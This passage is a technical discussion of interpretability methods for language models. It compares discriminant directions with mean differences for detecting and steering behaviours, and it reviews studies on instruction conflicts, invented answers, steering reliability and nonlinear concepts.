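If a push along v makes "where" less likely relative to "that", then changing the activation along v can change the output. This doesn't show that the model relies on v in ordinary text, because the push may create an activation that no text would produce. The effect may also not involve the later layers, because the residual stream carries the added vector directly to the unembedding. Ignoring normalisation, this direct path changes the difference between the two logits by about α(u_where − u_that)·v, and only the effect beyond this amount comes from later layers. If the output doesn't change, the model may ignore v, but the push may also have been too weak, or applied at the wrong layer or token.

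The second intervention removes the component along v, or more precisely fixes it at a neutral value c:

h ← h − (v·h − c)v

It is better to set c midway between the two clusters' average projections than to zero, which may be unusual for both. If "where" loses its advantage after spaces and "that" loses its advantage after objects, the output depended on this component. A null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because the same information may lie along other directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the clusters are still 0.94 standard deviations apart after we remove the component along w, whereas their means coincide if we remove the component along δ instead. In general, removing the component along w leaves the means ‖δ‖ sin θ apart, where θ is the angle between w and δ. At the angles of 63 to 76 degrees that Sadeghi and Becker measured, 89%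 to 97% of the distance remains.

The third intervention swaps the component between two inputs. With h_A from an occurrence of "spoon" and h_B from an occurrence of "kitchen", it sets

h_B ← h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The swap changes only the component of the "kitchen" activation along v, and the new value comes from real text, so the size of the change is realistic. A positive result shows that the natural difference along v accounts for part of the difference in output. To interpret a null result, the researcher also needs to swap the whole activation. If that changes the output and swapping the single component doesn't, the relevant difference lies mostly in other directions. If neither swap has an effect, the test was probably run at the wrong place. Swapping between "kitchen" and "garden", which belong to the same cluster, should change little.

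All three interventions need comparisons with changes of the same length in random directions. Random directions in 3,584 dimensions are an easy control to beat, because they mostly miss the axes along which activations vary. A stricter control is the difference between two randomly chosen physical nouns, rescaled to the same length. Repeating the test with δ shows whether the covariance correction helped or hurt. The researcher should also apply the same change to verbs or source code. If predictions worsen equally there, the intervention has damaged the model's processing in general and provides little evidence about objects and spaces.

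### Why w can detect well and steer badly

In the two-dimensional example, put the sibling's mean at the origin and the target's at (2, 0). The LDA direction is w = (2, −1.6), so the target's average score is 4. Moving from the origin along w, we reach that score at

4w/‖w‖² = 4(2, −1.6)/6.56 ≈ (1.22, −0.98)

A detector based on w gives this point the same score as the target's mean. But the means differ only in the first coordinate, and the step covers only 61% of that distance. It also moves the activation by about one standard deviation in the second coordinate. A later layer that reads only the first coordinate would respond as it would to a weak example of the target. If another layer uses the second coordinate to tell singular from plural, the step may change the grammar of the output.

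The share of the distance covered equals the squared cosine of the angle between w and δ, the difference between the means. With the cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker found, it would be only 6% to 21%. A larger α can cover the rest, but the activation then also moves perpendicular to δ by 1.9 to 3.9 times the length of δ.

Both directions are optimal in some sense. Of all the steps that raise the score by a given amount, the one along w is the shortest. The one along δ is the least unusual, meaning that it has the smallest Mahalanobis length relative to the clusters' spread. In the example, the step along w has length 1.56 and the step along δ has length 2. Measured against the spread, they are 3.47 and 3.33 standard deviations long. Since w is a filter and δ a pattern, it makes sense to measure with the first and move along the second:

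h_B ← h_B + [(w·h_A − w·h_B)/(w·δ)] δ

This gives "kitchen" exactly the score of "spoon" on w, but moves it in the direction in which the clusters differ on average.

δ does not necessarily steer better than w. A later layer may cancel noise the way LDA does, and it would then respond more strongly to a step along w than to a step of the same length in any other direction. δ also contains every average difference between the clusters, including any trace of a preceding preposition. Sadeghi and Becker, who studied the whole range of directions between w and δ, warn against treating λ = τ, where their detectors worked best, as a general compromise between detection and steering.

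### Conflicting instructions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested an LDA direction for both purposes. They gave models a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that contradicted the user's request. For example, one asked for JSON and the other for plain English. The benchmark has 41 such conflicts, and a program checks which instruction each response followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only about 10% of the time.

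The first task was to predict the outcome from the activation at the last token before the response. Some conflicts nearly always end the same way, so a classifier can do well without any activations. A classifier given only the conflict, the style of the two prompts and which side made which demand reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.80 in Llama and 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The mean difference did about as well, reaching 0.81 in Llama and 0.74 in Qwen. The LDA direction, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the IID mass-mean direction, reached 0.97 in Llama and 0.95 in Qwen. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to chance, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

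They then steered Llama at layer 12 on four of the conflicts, with 768 responses for each setting. They counted only coherent responses. This was necessary because at one setting, 27.6% of responses seemed to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of all responses were repetition loops.

| Direction | Accuracy in predicting the outcome | Share following the system prompt after steering |
|---|---|---|
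| No steering | – | 0.132 |
| Mean difference | 0.81 | not tested |
| LDA | 0.97 | 0.156 |
| Logistic regression, all conflicts | 0.92 | lower than for the average below |
| Logistic regression, one conflict | – | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of four one-conflict directions | – | 0.530 |

The best detector had almost no effect on which instruction won. However, the direction that steered best was an average of four logistic regression weight vectors, which are also filters, so a filter can steer. Averaging may have helped because each of the four directions corrects for noise specific to its own conflict. These corrections would partly cancel in the average, while any component common to all four would remain.

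An LDA direction computed with stronger shrinkage might also have steered better. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a ridge of only 10⁻⁶. If the covariance in their data had a scale similar to the τ of about 0.01 that Sadeghi and Becker found in the same Llama model, the ridge was about a ten-thousandth of τ and barely regularised the covariance. The resulting direction had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.022 with the mean difference, not much more than the 0.012 expected for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well LDA with stronger shrinkage would steer.

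The steering comparison also lacked two of the controls above, the mean difference and random directions, so we can't tell whether a random direction would have matched 0.156 or whether the mean difference would have matched 0.530. The success rate depends on an imperfect measure. One conflict set the present tense against the past, and the program identified the present mainly by the absence of past-tense verbs. After strong steering, the model sometimes avoided the past by writing in the future tense, and the program counted this as following the system prompt.

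### Code blocks and invented countries

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tests whether a direction that detects a behaviour also controls it, as research on refusal had suggested. It examines two other behaviours in Gemma-2-2B-it, using mean differences and directions built from vocabulary vectors, but not LDA.

When asked for JSON, the model always puts its answer in a code block. The paper subtracts the unembedding vector of the code-block marker from that of the opening brace and adds the result at layers 20 to 25. When the added vector was large enough, it removed the code block from every response. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions from irrelevant token pairs had this effect. The same direction also separates activations that lead to a code block from those that don't, so the paper treats it as a direction that both detects and controls the behavior.

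Adding this vector raises the brace's logit relative to the marker's almost by definition, through the direct path to the unembedding, so its success is weak evidence that later layers use the direction. The mean difference between activations with and without the wrapper was also nearly orthogonal to the vector. The paper's other experiment on format is more informative. Copying whole activations from a run without the wrapper into a run with one removed the wrapper in all ten trials. The activations at those layers therefore contain the difference between the two formats, but this test can't identify its direction.

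The second behaviour is inventing answers. The researchers asked 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real ones. The mean difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model invent more answers. A detector built from the vocabulary vectors of cautious and confident opening words lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. The cosine similarity between the two detectors was only 0.11. A third direction, which stops the model from answering, had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the vocabulary detector and −0.06 with the mean difference.

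The model may have information about which countries exist but fail to use it. Alternatively, the mean difference may represent something other than whether a country exists. Its nearest tokens were a semantic mixture, and the paper tentatively attributes it to differences in how the prompts were built. A direction that tracks a question's wording could separate the two groups perfectly, but there would be no reason to expect it to reduce invention. However, separate probes could also distinguish obscure real entities from familiar ones, which is harder to explain by wording alone.

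The paper also reports that removing the vocabulary detector's component hardly changed the model's prediction for Norlandia. This is not strong evidence that the model ignores the information, since the other, nearly orthogonal detector remained in place. The measure was also insensitive. The most likely next token was "Nor", with a probability of about 99%, and a response can start with "Norlandia" whether it invents a capital or says the country doesn't exist.

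The paper found that the cosine between a detecting direction and a controlling one doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. When the two directions were constructed separately, their cosine was close to chance for both format and invented answers. The behaviours differed in how well the controlling direction worked as a detector, with an AUROC of about 1 for format and 0.7 for invented answers. Because this comparison covers only two behaviours, it is a reason for further tests rather than a general rule.

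### What predicts reliable steering

Adding a direction can have the intended effect on average but fail on many individual inputs. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a large one later. The vector for each set was the mean difference between activations at the two answers, computed from 250 questions. It was added at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, and the change in the answers' logits was measured on 500 other questions. The logits changed in the wrong direction for about a third of all test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets, where 50% is the expected share if the vector has no systematic effect.

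Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were further apart along the mean difference, relative to their spread. For objects and spaces, this separation can be measured along δ without another experiment. Checking whether individual differences point in similar directions requires pairs of activations. The clusters have no natural pairs, but matched occurrences such as "the spoon" and "the attic" could be used.

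LDA separated the two groups completely even in one of the least steerable sets. Across the 36 sets, separation along the LDA direction had no significant correlation with separation along the mean difference. However, the thesis measured LDA separation on the same 1,000 activations it used to fit the direction. With 4,096 dimensions, such separation is expected whatever the labels, so the relation between steering and LDA separation on held-out activations remains open.

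Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖δ‖² / (total variance of one group + total variance of the other)

SNR had an overall correlation of 0.76 with steerability, the slope of the logit difference against steering strength. Controlling for either dataset or layer reduced this to 0.74. SNR ignores the correlations between coordinates that LDA uses. In the two-dimensional example, SNR is 1 whether or not the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, but the separation along the LDA direction is 3.33 with the correlation and 2.00 without it. A pair of siblings could therefore have a low SNR even if LDA separates them easily.

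Part of the relation may come from the length of the added vector. The thesis adds the mean difference δ at its full length, so a set with a larger δ gets a stronger intervention at the same nominal strength. It also reports that activation differences tend to be longer in the more steerable sets. The numerator of SNR is the squared length of δ, so the same concern applies to Bhattarai and Alhanai's results unless they rescaled their vectors. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would show whether length contributes to the relation.

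Bhattarai and Alhanai propose another explanation, that a high SNR means the mean difference has recovered the model's true feature direction. In simulated activations, where they knew that direction, SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched it. But the simulated noise does not depend on the group, so only sampling error can make the mean difference wrong, and SNR measures sampling error almost directly. If spaces usually follow "in" and objects usually follow "the", the mean difference will be systematically wrong, however high the SNR. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and that a third factor could drive both separation and steerability.

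Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is unique. The thesis tried seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors had similar average effects, although their cosine similarities were between 0.07 and 0.86. Even if adding δ to "kitchen" has the predicted effect, quite different vectors might do the same.

### Features defined by the model's response

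Some researchers would start by looking for directions to which the model responds unusually strongly, rather than finding a direction that separates two groups and then testing its effect. They reason that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features overlap and each slightly disturbs the others. To compute reliably, the model should suppress small disturbances in arbitrary directions but respond to changes along a real feature.

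Researchers tested whether Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B use such directions, taking the mean differences between activations for English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. They computed each difference from 30 prompts per class that differed only in the property being tested. At an early layer, they rotated the last token's activation towards a direction without changing its length, then measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Mean differences had an effect at much smaller angles than random directions. The random directions were a demanding control because they were differences between activations from unrelated texts and so lay along axes of high variance. Most directions from sparse autoencoders behaved like the random ones.

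The experiment uses mean differences to support a test for features, but it also assumes that mean differences are the best available examples of features, so it can't validate both the test and the assumption. The size of a response also doesn't show which difference caused it. A direction between two languages changes grammar, spelling and vocabulary together, and any of these could cause the response. The experiment didn't include LDA directions. For the nouns, one could turn activations by the same angle towards w, towards δ and along differences between random physical nouns, and check whether the outputs that change are the ones expected from the direction's name.

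The suppression of small changes is easiest to see when one moves gradually from one activation to another. In GPT-2 Large, for example, one can replace the early activation at the last token of "The house was big" with a series of points between it and the corresponding activation for "The house was in". For some pairs of prompts, the output hardly changes at first, then switches abruptly and stays close to the output for the second prompt. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. For other pairs, the output changes steadily.

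Plateaus become flatter with each layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLPs' outputs fixed removes the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed makes little difference. Each MLP is more sensitive near the boundary than on either side, and these differences build up over successive layers.

A null result at one strength is therefore hard to interpret. A push of a quarter of δ might leave "kitchen" on its plateau, while the full δ might take it across a boundary. Researchers should vary the strength and plot the logits, since a sudden switch in the generated text isn't enough to show a plateau. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, the code block was always present at strengths below 2.5 and never above 3.5, but the logits may have changed smoothly throughout, with the text switching when the brace's logit overtook the code-block marker's.

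### When one direction is the wrong unit

An intervention along a line can also fail because the model uses a curve. Suppose the model places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1, with October to March on the left half and April to September on the right. LDA separates the two halves perfectly with a vertical boundary, and δ = (1.29, 0) points from the left mean to the right one. Adding δ to December, at (−0.97, 0.26), gives (0.32, 0.26), which is only 0.41 from the centre. Adding it to October gives a point 1.41 from the centre. Neither result is close to a month, though rotating December by 180 degrees would take it to June. A failed intervention here wouldn't show that the model doesn't use the months' positions.

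If the property occupies several dimensions without being curved, the researcher can swap the components in a whole subspace, as the hierarchy interventions did with 150 to 250 dimensions. The control is then a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, because swapping a larger subspace replaces more of the activation and will tend to have a larger effect whatever the subspace represents.

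Shafran and colleagues use regions with local subspaces. Their mixture of factor analysers describes an activation in region k as

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the region's centroid, the ten columns of W_k are directions in which activations in that region vary, and z says how far the activation lies along each. They fitted models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In a region for the word "National", moving towards the centroid promoted words such as "Museum" and "Association". Individual columns promoted narrower groups, such as sports leagues or government committees.

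To test what the model uses, Shafran and colleagues selected the centroids and columns that best captured a particular variable and intervened on them. For the continent of a place in Gemma, they reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for sparse autoencoders and 84.2% for a method that learns a subspace from labelled examples. Centroids alone reached 86%. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, however, using only centroids reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%. The model thus uses both the choice of region and the position within it. An LDA direction between two siblings represents only the difference between their centroids and treats the variation within each cluster as noise to cancel.

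The sibling relation may be misleading because two sibling clusters may be parts of one concept. The direction between them would then describe a minor variation. Similarly, a language model classified 61% of the regions examined as having the same theme as at least one of their three nearest neighbours. For example, several regions together covered emotions.

For steering, they moved the activation a fraction α of the way to a centroid:

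h ← (1 − α)h + αμ_k

A language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for whether it expressed the intended concept. Centroids did better than autoencoder features and mean differences in most settings, but worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the centroid formula also shrinks everything else in the activation, while the other two methods only add a vector. Like centroid patching in Qwen, this experiment tests a centroid rather than the difference between two siblings.

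In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) define concepts without relying on linear structure. They compress activations into 50 dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method that tries to keep neighbours together, and then cluster the results with HDBSCAN. A concept is a dense region of any shape, so it has no single direction to add or remove. Across nine models, a median of only 45% of tokens fell into any concept, and the share declined from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones.

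Specht and colleagues used a language model to label the concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. More than 93% were best explained by the input tokens, and none by the predicted next tokens alone. Concepts that involved both became more common towards the last layers. These labels are only descriptions. The study used the concepts to compare layers and models but did not test interventions. Showing that a model uses a curved region therefore takes the same evidence as showing that it uses a direction.

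### A separator as a measurement

A direction that doesn't steer a model can still predict its behavior well. The LDA direction of Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted which instruction Llama would follow far better than the conflict and prompt styles did, although adding it had little effect. That prediction is enough for someone who only wants a warning before the model ignores its system prompt.

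If scores on w match people's judgments of new nouns as objects or spaces, a researcher can use them to search a large body of text, find borderline uses of "car", or see at which layer the distinction becomes readable. The scores have to work on the kind of text the researcher is studying, and they have to do better than a simpler method, such as a look-up table that gives each noun one label. If the table predicts the judgments equally well, w adds nothing as a measurement, even if the model uses the direction.
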